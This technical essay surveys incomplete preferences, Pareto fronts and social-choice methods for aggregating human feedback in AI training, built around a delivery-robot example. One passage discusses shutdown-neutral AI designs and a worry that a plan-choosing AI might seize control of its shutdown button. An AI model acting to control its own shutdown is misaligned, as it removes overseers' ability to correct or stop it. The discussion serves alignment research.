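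Inertia can make choices look circular. The robot keeps Fast when offered Careful and keeps Careful when offered Fast+, but it swaps Fast for Fast+ when offered Fast+. An observer who reads each choice as a preference would conclude that the robot prefers Fast to Careful, Careful to Fast+, and Fast+ to Fast. But none of these choices leaves the robot worse off. Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, argues that intransitive choices can be rational when the preferences behind them are incomplete.

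Inertia can miss gains. Suppose the robot starts with Fast, and the dispatcher will swap Fast for Careful and then Careful for Fast+. Together the swaps are a clear improvement, but an inert robot refuses the first one. John Wentworth once used an agent that never trades between two pizza toppings as an example of harmless incompleteness. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell retract this and argue that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy. They are right about a robot that judges each swap by itself, but one that compares the final results of whole plans would accept both swaps, because together they turn Fast into Fast+.

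### Choosing a plan and remembering the alternatives

In the original example, the robot has three plans, which end in Fast+, Careful and Fast. If it chooses among them before the first offer, it never selects Fast, because Fast+ is better. It may still select Careful, which requires refusing the second swap. If it plans again when that swap is offered and considers only the options still available, Fast is again as acceptable as Careful. The robot therefore needs some record of the past as well as the ability to look ahead.

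Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, provides one. It extends a rule for single choices from Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Bradley's rule, Strong Maximality, eliminates every option that is worse than another, then every remaining option that ties with an eliminated one. For transitive preferences like the robot's, this leaves exactly the maximal options. Petersen's rule allows a plan if

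1. it is strongly maximal among the plans still available, and
2. no other such plan was more choiceworthy earlier.

After the first swap, Fast and Careful both meet the first condition. Of the two, only Careful was acceptable at the start, so the robot keeps Careful. The rule also prevents a loss in the series of four offers. At the start, only Fast+ and Careful are acceptable, so the robot declines the first two offers, may take Careful at the third, and keeps Fast+ at the fourth.

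Petersen proves results for several ways of planning, all for agents with Suzumura-consistent preferences:

| How the agent plans | Chance events allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Picks an acceptable plan and reconsiders at each step | None, or those whose probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards | A plan is acceptable later exactly when it was acceptable earlier |
| Predicts its own later choices | Any | The same |
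| Commits to its first plan | Any | It never carries out a plan that was unacceptable at the start |

The results in the first two rows use Dynamic Strong Maximality. When there are chance events, they also assume that the agent's preferences stay fixed and that it values a plan by weighting what follows each event by that event's probability. The rule's second condition matters because, as Petersen shows, an agent that predicts its own choices but uses only Strong Maximality may fail to be opportunistic.

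Avoiding the loss this way means giving up Decision-Tree Separability. At the fourth offer, the robot refuses (0, 9) because it could have had Careful, which is no longer available. Gustafsson objects that a missed option is a sunk cost and that only preferences among the remaining options should guide the choice.

But people who fall for sunk costs accept something worse than they could now have, as when they sit through a dull film because they paid for the ticket. Under Petersen's rule, the robot uses the past only to decide between options when neither is better, so it never chooses an option it ranks below another available one. Gustafsson could answer that the robot still has no reason at that moment to favour Fast+ over (0, 9). That may be a problem for a theory of rational agents, but a designer can program the rule without giving the robot such a reason.

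### Whether the robot has completed its preferences after all

In a comment on Petersen's post, Wentworth objects that the rule only moves the problem to the start, because the agent picks one of several acceptable plans and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen answers that other plans were equally permissible, so the agent's behavior doesn't show what it prefers.

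Wentworth is right about a single run, because every maximal option is at the top of some completion of the partial order. A robot that ends up with Careful behaves as though it had preferred Careful from the start.

The claim fails across separate choices. In Petersen's counterexample, adapted to the robot, the robot first chooses from Fast, Fast+ and Careful. It may pick Careful one day and Fast+ the next, so a complete ranking would have to treat these two as tied. Suppose the robot then chooses from Fast+, Careful and Careful+ (0, 11). If Fast+ and Careful were tied, Careful+ would beat both and the robot would always choose it. But the robot may still choose Fast+. No complete ranking therefore allows all the choices the robot might make, unless the designer has told it to resolve every gap in its preferences by the same fixed rule.

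Whether choices are separate depends on whether their scores add up. Suppose the robot makes two deliveries a day, the overseer cares about the day's totals, and the robot knows both sets of options in advance. In the morning it can choose Fast or Careful+, and in the afternoon Fast+ or Careful.

| Morning | Afternoon | Day's total | Weights on speed that lead to these choices |
|---|---|---|---|
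| Fast | Fast+ | (21, 0) | above 0.52 |
| Careful+ | Fast+ | (11, 11) | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| Careful+ | Careful | (0, 21) | below 0.48 |
| Fast | Careful | (10, 10) | none |

The second day dominates the last, so a robot that chose Fast in the morning has to choose Fast+ in the afternoon to avoid a dominated day, even though Fast+ and Careful are incomparable. Each of the other three days is consistent with a fixed exchange rate. The same holds for non-dominated totals in general if the robot may randomize and the overseer cares about expected totals, because the achievable totals then form a convex set, and every non-dominated point of a convex set maximizes some weighted sum. A robot that avoids dominated totals over a long series of choices therefore acts as if it had one exchange rate throughout.

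Petersen uses a problem of the same form to argue the opposite. If the robot values the two deliveries separately, no single complete ranking makes all three acceptable days optimal. A tie between Fast and Careful+, for example, would make Fast+ better than Careful and rule out the third day. So the robot acts on some exchange rate, but its preferences don't determine which one.

Another commenter concludes that if complete preferences could have produced any given run, the designer might as well build an agent with complete preferences. This is correct if the designer only wants a non-dominated result, and choosing the weights at the start is then simpler. An agent with incomplete preferences is useful when the designer wants to leave the choice of weights open, for instance so that the overseer can make it.

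Petersen wants preference gaps because of the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for AI systems that don't resist being shut down. Such a system would lack a preference between trajectories in which people shut it down at different times, which is meant to remove any reason to spend resources influencing the shutdown button. Wentworth worries that a system that chooses a plan at the start might choose one that controls the button. Petersen agrees that Dynamic Strong Maximality alone doesn't prevent this and relies on further conditions in Thornley's proposal, but he hadn't yet formally characterized an agent that satisfies them all.

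### Offers the robot didn't foresee

The robot may not know what offers are coming. Suppose it swaps Fast+ for Careful, believing that this is the end of the matter, and the dispatcher then unexpectedly offers Fast. An extended version of the rule, which also looks back at options from before the surprise, tells it to refuse. The robot now reliably picks Careful over Fast, although it ranks neither above the other. Petersen calls this effect trammelling and proves limits on it for problems without chance events:

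- If the surprise brings new choices but no new outcomes, the robot remains as free as before to choose among the outcomes that were acceptable at the start.
- If preferences are transitive, the robot remains free to choose among available outcomes that are mutually incomparable and that no outcome beats.
- Suppose comparability is transitive too, so that the outcomes fall into classes, with every pair comparable within a class and no pair comparable across classes. Then the number of outcomes among which choice is sure to stay free is at least the number of classes.

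Petersen concludes from these results that full completion won't occur. But the last result doesn't cover most Pareto rankings. Ideal (10, 10) dominates both Fast and Careful, so each is comparable with Ideal, though they aren't comparable with each other. Comparability therefore isn't transitive once Ideal is among the outcomes. The second result still applies, but its guarantee covers only outcomes that nothing dominates.

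Surprises can also cause losses that no choice rule prevents. If a robot takes Careful and then discovers that the other branch led to Ideal, it has missed a better delivery. A robot with complete preferences and the same false beliefs could make the same mistake.

### Choosing actions or choosing a policy

In reinforcement learning, these losses can occur without a dispatcher. Suppose one corridor leads straight to Fast+, while another leads to a hub where the robot can choose Fast or Careful. A learner might store the non-dominated scores it can still reach from each state, then take any action that leads to one of them. At the start, the first corridor qualifies because of Fast+ and the second because of Careful. At the hub, Fast and Careful both qualify. A robot that picks at random among qualifying actions ends up with Fast a quarter of the time, although each action it took was maximal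 at the time.

An agent that considers only immediate rewards can do worse on every objective than it would under another plan. For example, the earlier agent gets less of both rewards if it keeps choosing (1, 1) than if it alternates between (3, 0) and (0, 3).

Choosing one policy from the front and keeping to it avoids the problem, because no feasible policy dominates the one the robot runs. If policies may depend on the past and the designer compares them by their average scores, the robot also never has to follow a dominated continuation. Suppose a different continuation had better average scores at some point the robot could reach. Switching to it there would improve the whole policy's average scores in proportion to the chance of reaching that point. The new policy would then dominate the original, which is impossible because the original is on the front.

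A continuation can be non-dominated even when the whole policy is dominated, which is why choosing step by step can produce a dominated policy. Continuing with Fast is non-dominated at the hub, but going to the hub and then continuing with it is dominated by Fast+. To keep to a policy, the robot must remember which policy it chose or apply the same positive weights at every step. If it uses a high weight on care to choose the corridor and a high weight on speed at the hub, it ends up with Fast again.

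The guarantee applies to the policy's expected scores, so individual trajectories can still turn out worse than they would have under a dominated policy. Suppose a shortcut is open nine times out of ten, and the delivery scores (15, 0) when it is open and (5, 0) when it is blocked. The average is (14, 0), so taking the shortcut dominates Fast+, but one run in ten turns out worse than Fast+ would have been. A robot that maximizes a single expected utility takes the same kind of risk.

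The guarantee also assumes that the overseer's preferences don't change during the run. If the overseer sends the robot to the hub for careful delivery and then learns that the parcel is urgent, Fast may become the right choice, even though Fast+ would have been better from the start. A robot that kept to Careful would avoid a dominated result by ignoring what the overseer now wants.

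## Preferences gathered from people who disagree

Suppose three people oversee the delivery robot instead of one. Each has a complete ranking of the deliveries, and they agree on every score for speed and care, but they weigh the two differently.

| Person | First | Second | Third | What the person values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Fast | Middling | Careful | Speed |
| Ben | Middling | Careful | Fast | The lower of the two scores, then care |
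| Chloe | Careful | Fast | Middling | The total, with slightly more weight on care |

Nobody's ranking has a gap, so any gap in the robot's target must come from the disagreement between them.

### Unanimity, majority and average rank

The most cautious way to combine the rankings is to put one delivery above another only if everyone does. All three people prefer Middling to Poor, but they don't all agree on the order of any two of Fast, Middling and Careful, so those three deliveries stay on the Pareto front. This rule is Pareto dominance with each person's ranking as a criterion, in place of speed and care.

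Majority voting ranks every pair. Ana and Chloe put Fast above Middling, Ana and Ben put Middling above Careful, and Ben and Chloe put Careful above Fast. These preferences form a cycle, known as a Condorcet cycle. Averaging the ranks gives a three-way tie, because each delivery comes first once, second once and third once.

In a cycle, the majority ranks every pair, so the options are comparable and only transitivity fails. Every option loses to another, as in the earlier cycle among the policies Steady, Bold and Patchy, so the front is empty. The front for speed and care doesn't help resolve the cycle either, because it contains Fast, Middling and Careful whatever the votes are.

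No voting rule avoids the problem entirely. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking. He required that the group follow unanimous preferences and that its ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two. He proved that with three or more options, only a dictatorship meets all these conditions. A rule that ranks one option above another only when everyone agrees escapes the theorem by leaving other pairs unranked, but it gives everyone a veto. According to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), avoiding dictators, oligarchies and vetoes requires letting other options affect how the group ranks a pair, as ranking by average rank does.

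### Harsanyi's case for one ranking

Arrow's rules use only the order in which people rank the options. The best-known argument for merging preferences also uses their strength. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that AI researchers who make this argument usually appeal to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It has these conditions:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
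- The group's preferences satisfy them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.
- Everyone uses the same probabilities, and so does the group.

The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect any ranking:

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

The proof starts by listing everyone's expected utility from a lottery. If two lotteries have the same list, everyone is indifferent between them, so the group's utility depends only on the list. Mixing two lotteries averages their lists, and by the axioms it also averages the group's utilities. A function that preserves averages in this way is a weighted sum plus a constant. If the group must also prefer a lottery whenever someone prefers it and nobody objects, the weights can all be positive.

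The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Suppose each person gives 1 to their favourite delivery, 0.5 to the second and 0 to the third. With equal weights, all three deliveries total 1.5. If we double Ana's utilities, which changes none of her preferences, Fast wins with 2.5. Someone has to decide how one person's gain compares with another's, just as someone had to decide how speed compares with care. For this reason, *Policy Aggregation* (2024) strongly favours methods that ignore each person's scale, and it adapts voting rules to policies. There are infinitely many policies, so instead of counting those a person ranks below a given one, the adapted rules measure the share of the space of achievable behaviour that those policies occupy.

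Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that the group's ranking is complete. Without that assumption, the group could use a unanimity ranking, which places one lottery above another only when everyone agrees. This ranking satisfies all the conditions of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem, with one utility per person. Harsanyi's result therefore can't persuade someone who doubts that a group needs a complete ranking.

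The condition on probabilities excludes many real disagreements. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the theorem fails if people hold different subjective probabilities. Suppose the usual route scores (6, 6) for speed and care. One person values only speed and is sure that a shortcut scores (10, 0). Another values only care and is sure that it scores (0, 10). Both prefer the shortcut. But whatever probability the group gives to each possibility, the shortcut's expected scores add up to 10, while the usual route's add up to 12. A group that weights the two people equally must therefore reject the shortcut.

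Another objection is that adding up utilities can be unfair. A policy that gives three people utilities of 1, 1 and 0 has a higher total than one that gives each of them 0.6. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) criticizes maximizing preference satisfaction as "blind to considerations of distributive justice" and describes a democratic alternative, in which people settle on principles for AI through voting and discussion. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that even someone who accepts Harsanyi's ideal may do better in practice with a rule that doesn't add up utilities.

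### What one reward fitted to everyone represents

Training a single reward on many people's answers merges those people's preferences, whether or not the designers intend it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains how this happens, using the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input. The main example here is the identity of the person answering.

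They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option wins against the others. The rule, named after the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, is equivalent to ranking by average rank. A proof in Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, looks at the best-fitting reward r, where every option y satisfies

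average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y beats z)

The left side is the win rate the model predicts for y, where σ is the Bradley-Terry formula, and the right side is y's actual win rate. If the prediction were too low, raising r(y) would improve the fit. Because the predicted win rate rises with the reward, the option with the higher actual win rate must have the higher reward. This assumes unlimited data and a model that can give every option any reward.

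Each delivery wins half of its comparisons among Ana, Ben and Chloe, so the fitted reward is the same for all three deliveries. The model therefore predicts an even split on each pair, but the actual split is always two to one.

The tie also breaks if the dataset includes a near-copy of Middling that all three people consider exactly as good as the original. Counting a tie as half a win, the win rates are now 56% for Fast, 50% for each version of Middling and 44% for Careful. Nobody has changed their mind about the original deliveries, but Fast comes first because most of the three people also prefer it to the copy. Halpern and colleagues consider this a natural problem for language models, which tend to produce many rewordings of the same answer.

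Borda count also doesn't account for how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 0.5 units of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6. But the response that mentions it loses 80% of comparisons, so the fitted reward is higher for the response that leaves it out.

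More data of the same kind would not help. If low-income students gained only 1, the average would be −0.2 and leaving the grant out would be right, but no comparison would change. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons. The fitted reward does give the right order if each option's utility varies around its average by independent random amounts drawn from the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution. This assumption fits careless answering better than differences between rich and poor students.

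Halpern and colleagues say that Borda count favours breadth of acceptability rather than depth of support. This can produce a sensible compromise or a bland answer that nobody much likes. They also note that many developers first reduce people's judgements on each pair to the majority's choice. The fitted reward then follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many majority contests an option wins. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, this rule produces another three-way tie.

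People who know the rule may have a reason to misreport their preferences. If Ana fears Careful more than she hopes for Fast, she can claim that Middling is her favourite and Fast her second choice. Middling then wins outright, so she avoids the risk that the tie breaks in favour of Careful.

### Disagreement as information or as error

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the model learn a range of utilities for each option instead of one number. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters judged how helpful a chatbot's answers were and others judged how harmless they were, without telling the model which criterion each rater had used. In one version of the method, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A designer can use such a drop to detect a hidden disagreement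 without knowing its source.

The range can also make the model more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. That share fell to 13.4% when another version of the new method scored each answer near the bottom of its range, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

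A range of values for each option doesn't record who values the option most and who values it least. Suppose Fast is worth 1 to one person and 0 to another, and Careful is the reverse. Both deliveries range from 0 to 1, so a model that stores only ranges can't distinguish a day with two Fast deliveries, which benefits only one person, from a day with one of each, which benefits both.

*RE-PO* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach and treats disagreement as a sign of unreliable annotators. It estimates each annotator's reliability and gives less weight to those who score low. In tests on MultiPref, a dataset that identifies its annotators, the method improved two small language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on a standard automated benchmark. It rated most annotators reliable and gave less weight to a "nontrivial tail" of others.

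Some people in that tail may have been careless, and others may have had consistent but unusual preferences. An automated judge's overall score can't distinguish the two groups or show whether the model now serves the second one worse. Asking people the same questions again could help separate them, since careless people tend to contradict themselves more often.

### A set of policies without group labels

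The main alternatives to a single reward differ in what they need to know about the people.

| Method | What it needs to know about groups | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto-optimal preference learning | Nothing in training, but a few comparisons from a group to choose its policy | A set of policies or rewards |
| Maximin training | The number of groups, and which answers come from the same person | One policy |
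| Nash learning | Nothing | One policy, which may randomize |
| Groupwise learning | A list of groups, and who belongs to each | One policy that can treat groups differently |

In *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) treat each comparison in the dataset as a separate objective. A policy meets an objective if it makes the preferred behaviour more likely than the rejected one. They define a group as people who rank all the recorded behaviour identically, and they argue that the best policy for each group is on the Pareto front if there is no noise.

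Their formal definition of Pareto optimality is too strict, because it requires a policy to get some comparison right that every other policy gets wrong. With ordinary dominance, the idea works for rankings if each group has compared every pair. If a ranking matches all of one group's answers, any other ranking that matches a second group's conflicting answer must get one of the first group's answers wrong, so no ranking dominates the original.

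The front always contains each person's ranking, but it can also contain rankings that nobody holds, so we can't tell from the front alone which rankings belong to real people. Ana, Ben and Chloe's answers include both directions for each of the three pairs, making six statements. Each of the six possible rankings matches exactly three of these statements, so all six rankings are on the front, including "Fast, Careful, Middling", which none of the three people holds.

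To find the set, the algorithm starts with random candidates and shuffles the comparisons. It goes through them one at a time and keeps only the candidates that get each one right, skipping any comparison that all remaining candidates get wrong. The survivor goes into the next generation. After repeating this many times, reshuffling each time, the algorithm makes small random changes to the survivors and repeats the whole process. Earlier comparisons take priority, so different orders favour different groups.

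Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid with two doors, where one group preferred the top door and the other the bottom. The method found a good policy for each group, while a baseline that trained several policies in the usual way served only one. The researchers also simulated a robot arm, with one group that wanted fast movements and another that wanted slow, safe ones. Over ten runs, the method tended to find better policies for each group than the baseline did, as well as a fairer compromise.

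They also repeated the chatbot test with Llama-2-7b, a language model from 2023. Averaging the rewards in the set gave a harmful-answer rate of 17.6%, compared with 25.1% for a single reward. Using a low percentile reduced the rate to 15.0%, slightly worse than the 13.4% that Siththaranjan and colleagues reached. All these experiments had two known sources of disagreement, so they don't show how well the method separates the many overlapping differences in a real population.

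### Training for the worst-off group

If everyone has to share one policy, a designer can choose the one that is best for whoever it serves worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, do this for groups of users. The designer sets the number of groups, and the algorithm works out who belongs to each:

1. Start with one reward model per group.
2. Assign each user to the model that best predicts that user's answers.
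3. Retrain each model on its own users, and repeat until the groups settle.
4. Train the policy, at each step improving it for the group that currently has the lowest score.

In the Harsanyi example, every delivery gives Ana, Ben or Chloe a utility of 0. Choosing each delivery a third of the time gives everyone an expected utility of 0.5. No policy can give all three more than that, because their utilities always add up to 1.5.

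Chakraborty and colleagues motivate the method with what they call an impossibility result, a lower bound on how much a group loses under a policy trained on a single reward, compared with the group's own best policy. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks. But when groups want different things, every shared policy, including the maximin one, is worse for some group than that group's own best policy. The result therefore shows that training on a single reward causes a loss, but not that another shared policy could avoid it.

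Tests on a larger model, Tulu2-7B, used GPT-4 to simulate users from two groups. When the groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70.4% of the time. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy for the second group fell to 42.0%, worse than guessing. The grouping algorithm sorted all the users correctly after four rounds.

Chakraborty and colleagues then measured how often each trained model's answers beat those of the original model:

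| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, first group ten times larger | 55.1% | 45.1% |

The maximin model learned from groups of equal size, so the second row is the fair comparison. The eight-point advantage for the second group is encouraging, but the test had only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 both simulated the users and judged the answers.

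Maximin also requires a common scale, which Bradley-Terry data don't provide. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards wouldn't change any predictions, but that group would then look better off, and the algorithm might stop helping it. The designer therefore has to fix a zero point for each group, such as the original model's score.

### A policy that no rival beats

Nash learning doesn't need utilities or groups. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a model to predict how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer one answer to another. They then look for the policy with the best result against its toughest rival:

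π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

Choosing a policy when people disagree can be treated as a game in which two players each pick a policy, and the policy whose answer people prefer wins. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by switching policies. Because the game is symmetric, an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any rival.

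The preferences of Ana, Ben and Chloe form a cycle, so they don't produce a ranking, but the solution is still a single policy, which picks each delivery a third of the time. Against a rival that always picks Fast, this policy ties when it picks Fast, wins a third of the votes when it picks Middling and two thirds when it picks Careful, for an average of half.

The Nash policy is also less sensitive to small changes in the population. Suppose 36% of users share Ana's ranking, 32% Ben's and 32% Chloe's. A robot that maximizes the fitted reward always picks Fast, because it has the highest win rate, 52%. If Ben's group grows to 36% and Ana's falls to 32%, the robot always picks Middling instead. The Nash policy changes less, from 36% Fast, 28% Middling and 36% Careful to 36% Fast, 36% Middling and 28% Careful. Munos and colleagues give a similar example and argue that the mixture better reflects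 the diversity of people's preferences.

That argument doesn't extend to cases without a cycle. If one option beats every other by a majority, the Nash policy always picks it. If 80% of users are high-income, for example, it never mentions the Pell Grant. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves that Nash learning reproduces a voting rule called maximal lotteries. The paper counts this rule's respect for majorities as an advantage over training on a single reward, though a minority with a lot to lose may disagree.

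*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward can reproduce every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. Under a standard model of random rankings with at least three people, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. But if one answer beats all the others, the Nash policy can choose it every time, even when the others form a cycle. The high probability of cycles therefore doesn't establish how often the Nash policy needs to randomize.

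Munos and colleagues tested their method on summarizing text, with a large language model as the judge. In 59.8% of comparisons, the judge preferred their best model's summaries to those of a model trained on a single reward. They warn that this is not a fair comparison of the two approaches, because the result also depends on the quality of the preference and reward models. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) develops a more stable training method and applies it to language models.

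There is also a theoretical argument for Nash learning from average utility, the quantity that comparisons can't identify. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's distortion as the highest average utility that any single policy could achieve divided by what the method achieves, in the worst case. They assume that each person answers according to a Bradley-Terry model. Let β measure how consistently people choose the option they value more, with utilities between 0 and 1. Nash learning's distortion then approaches

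(β/2) · (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

The guaranteed bound on distortion is about 1.08 for β = 1 and 5 for β = 10. It rises as people become more consistent because someone who always picks the better option reveals nothing about how much better it is. No method that asks each person for one comparison can guarantee less distortion. Training on a single reward does worse, and its distortion has no upper limit if the pairs to compare are chosen unevenly enough.

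### When the policy can depend on the person

These guarantees assume that everyone gets the same policy. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, drop this assumption, since a chatbot with user accounts often has some information about the person it is answering. If half the users value only one answer and the other half only another, any fixed policy has an average utility of 0.5, while a policy that takes the user's identity as input can reach 1.

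The designer lists the groups in advance, and the system needs each user's group memberships in both training and use. Groups may overlap, so training a separate policy for every combination of ten groups could split the data into 1,024 parts. To avoid this, Brodkey and colleagues train one policy that draws on all of a user's groups. They prove that it approaches Nash learning's distortion bound within every listed group at once. Small groups need more data. The bound improves towards 1 when a group's members share a favourite.

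The first test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. For the group that fared worst, the average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The second test used ratings generated by a language model for six answers to one question. Neither test involved training a language model. The method's guarantee covers only groups that the designer listed.

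Knowing who belongs to which group helps only if people can receive different things. The robot can give Ana, Ben and Chloe each their favourite kind of delivery if they send separate parcels. But if they are all waiting for the same parcel, it can make only one delivery, and someone still has to decide whose ranking to override.

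## Whether a front can be learned from comparisons and computed

To find a Pareto front, an agent must learn the objectives from an overseer's answers and then find policies for many trade-offs between them. Standard tools exist for both steps when there is a single utility. The agent then needs only one policy, and it can learn the utility by minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss, which is convex in the difference in utility. On a convex function, a search that keeps going downhill can't get stuck in a dip above the lowest level.

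Drago and colleagues (2026) study what changes when the expert may also answer "incomparable". In what they call comparison-based reinforcement learning, the agent infers a vector utility from the expert's four labels (better, worse, equal and incomparable). A standard multi-objective method then computes the policies.

### Why the loss is no longer convex

The agent needs a model that turns the difference between two trajectories' utilities into a probability for each label. Drago and colleagues require these answers to be the likeliest:

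| Difference in utility | Likeliest answer |
|---|---|
| The first trajectory is ahead on every objective, by an ever larger amount | Better |
| The first trajectory is behind on every objective, by an ever larger amount | Worse |
| The difference shrinks to zero on every objective | Equal |
| The first trajectory is ahead on some objectives and behind on others, by the same ever larger amount | Incomparable |

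They prove that with two or more objectives, no model can meet these requirements and also have a convex loss for every label. The loss is the negative logarithm of the label's probability. For two objectives, the proof follows the line of differences (x, −x), on which speed rises as care falls, from one end to the other:

1. At both ends, "incomparable" must be the likeliest of four answers, so its probability there is above 1/4 and its loss levels off. A convex function that levels off at both ends is constant. "Incomparable" therefore has the same probability, p, all along the line, including at zero.
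2. At zero, "equal" must be the likeliest answer, so its probability is above p. This means p is below 1/2.
3. If "equal" kept some probability at one end, convexity would prevent its probability from falling on the way there, so it would still be above p. But "incomparable" must be likeliest at the ends. The probability of "equal" therefore falls to zero at both.
4. "Better" and "worse" then share the remaining 1 − p at each end. Each must be below p, so each is above 1 − 2p, which is positive. Their losses also level off at both ends, so their probabilities are constant too.
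5. If the other three probabilities are constant, so is the probability of "equal". It is zero at the ends, so it is zero everywhere, which contradicts the requirement that "equal" be likeliest at zero.

The difficulty comes from the need to distinguish ties from conflicts. With two objectives, a designer could merge "equal" and "incomparable" into one "no preference" label and use an ordinary tie model based on the sum of the two scores. That model's loss is convex, but it would learn only the sum, so it would treat Fast and Careful as tied.

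### The multi-objective Bradley-Terry model

Drago and colleagues propose a model that meets the four requirements and accepts the non-convex loss. Let δ be the list of differences between two trajectories' utilities, with one entry per objective. Each label gets a score:

- better: (δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
- worse: −(δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
- equal: α
- incomparable: γ · D(δ) + β

D(δ) measures how unevenly the objectives differ. It is the square root of the sum of (δᵢ − m)², where m is the average of the entries of δ. With two objectives, it equals |δ₁ − δ₂| / √2. The parameters α and β reflect how readily the expert answers "equal" and "incomparable", and γ reflects how sensitive the expert is to conflict. A label's probability is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all four labels. With one objective and no "incomparable" label, the model is a 1970 extension of the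 Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. Without ties as well, it is the Bradley-Terry model.

We can try the model on the delivery robot with γ = 0.5, α = 0.5 and β = 0. For Fast against Careful, δ is (10, −10). "Better" and "worse" both score 0, "equal" scores 0.5, and "incomparable" scores 0.5 × 20/√2, or about 7.07. The probability of "incomparable" is therefore

e^7.07 / (1 + 1 + e^0.5 + e^7.07) ≈ 0.997

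Other pairs are less clear-cut:

| Pair | δ | Better | Worse | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Careful | (10, −10) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| Middling and Poor | (1, 1) | 47% | 6% | 29% | 17% |
| Fast and a delivery scoring (0, 0) | (10, 0) | 80% | under 0.1% | 1% | 19% |
| Fast and a delivery scoring (0, 1) | (10, −1) | 64% | under 0.1% | 1% | 35% |

In the third row, Fast dominates the other delivery, so "better" should be the most likely answer. But "better" scores 5 and "incomparable" scores 7.07 × γ, so "incomparable" becomes more likely once γ is above about 0.71. With γ = 1, the expert would call this pair incomparable 89% of the time. This error occurs because D(δ) is large whenever the trajectories differ by unequal amounts across objectives, even if every objective favours the same trajectory.

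To rule this out, Drago and colleagues also require "better" to be more likely than "incomparable" whenever one trajectory dominates the other. With two objectives, γ must then be below 0.71, and with three it must be between about 0.31 and 0.61. With four or more, no value of γ meets all the requirements.

In the last row of the table, speed and care conflict, but the model still makes "better" the most likely answer. When γ is 0.5, this happens whenever the gain in speed is more than about 5.8 times the loss in care. The model can therefore represent an overseer who is sure that ten points of speed are worth more than one point of care but can't compare closer cases.

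It can also fit the small-improvement judgements that the ordinary Bradley-Terry model couldn't. If we multiply all the robot's scores by ten, the expert calls Fast+ better than Fast about 80% of the time and almost always calls both incomparable with Careful.

However, the model contains an exchange rate between the objectives. The score for "better" minus the score for "worse" is the difference in total utility, even for pairs that the expert usually calls incomparable. Keeping only the "better" and "worse" answers therefore gives exactly a Bradley-Terry model of the total. If experts behave as this model assumes, the usual practice of discarding incomparable pairs doesn't bias the learned total. The "incomparable" labels are still useful because they show where the objectives conflict.

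### What the labels can identify

Drago and colleagues analyse learning when utility is linear in known features of a trajectory, such as how often the robot visits each place. They measure error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the expert's label probabilities and the learned ones. If training finds the lowest possible loss, the bound on this error is proportional, up to constants and logarithms, to

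k · d^1.5 / √N

where k is the number of features, d the number of objectives and N the number of comparisons. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound.

Training may instead stop at a local minimum. The bound then has a second term that is proportional to the share of pairs the expert calls incomparable and doesn't shrink with more data. The guarantee is therefore weakest for problems with a lot of conflict, which are the ones that need a Pareto front. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound.

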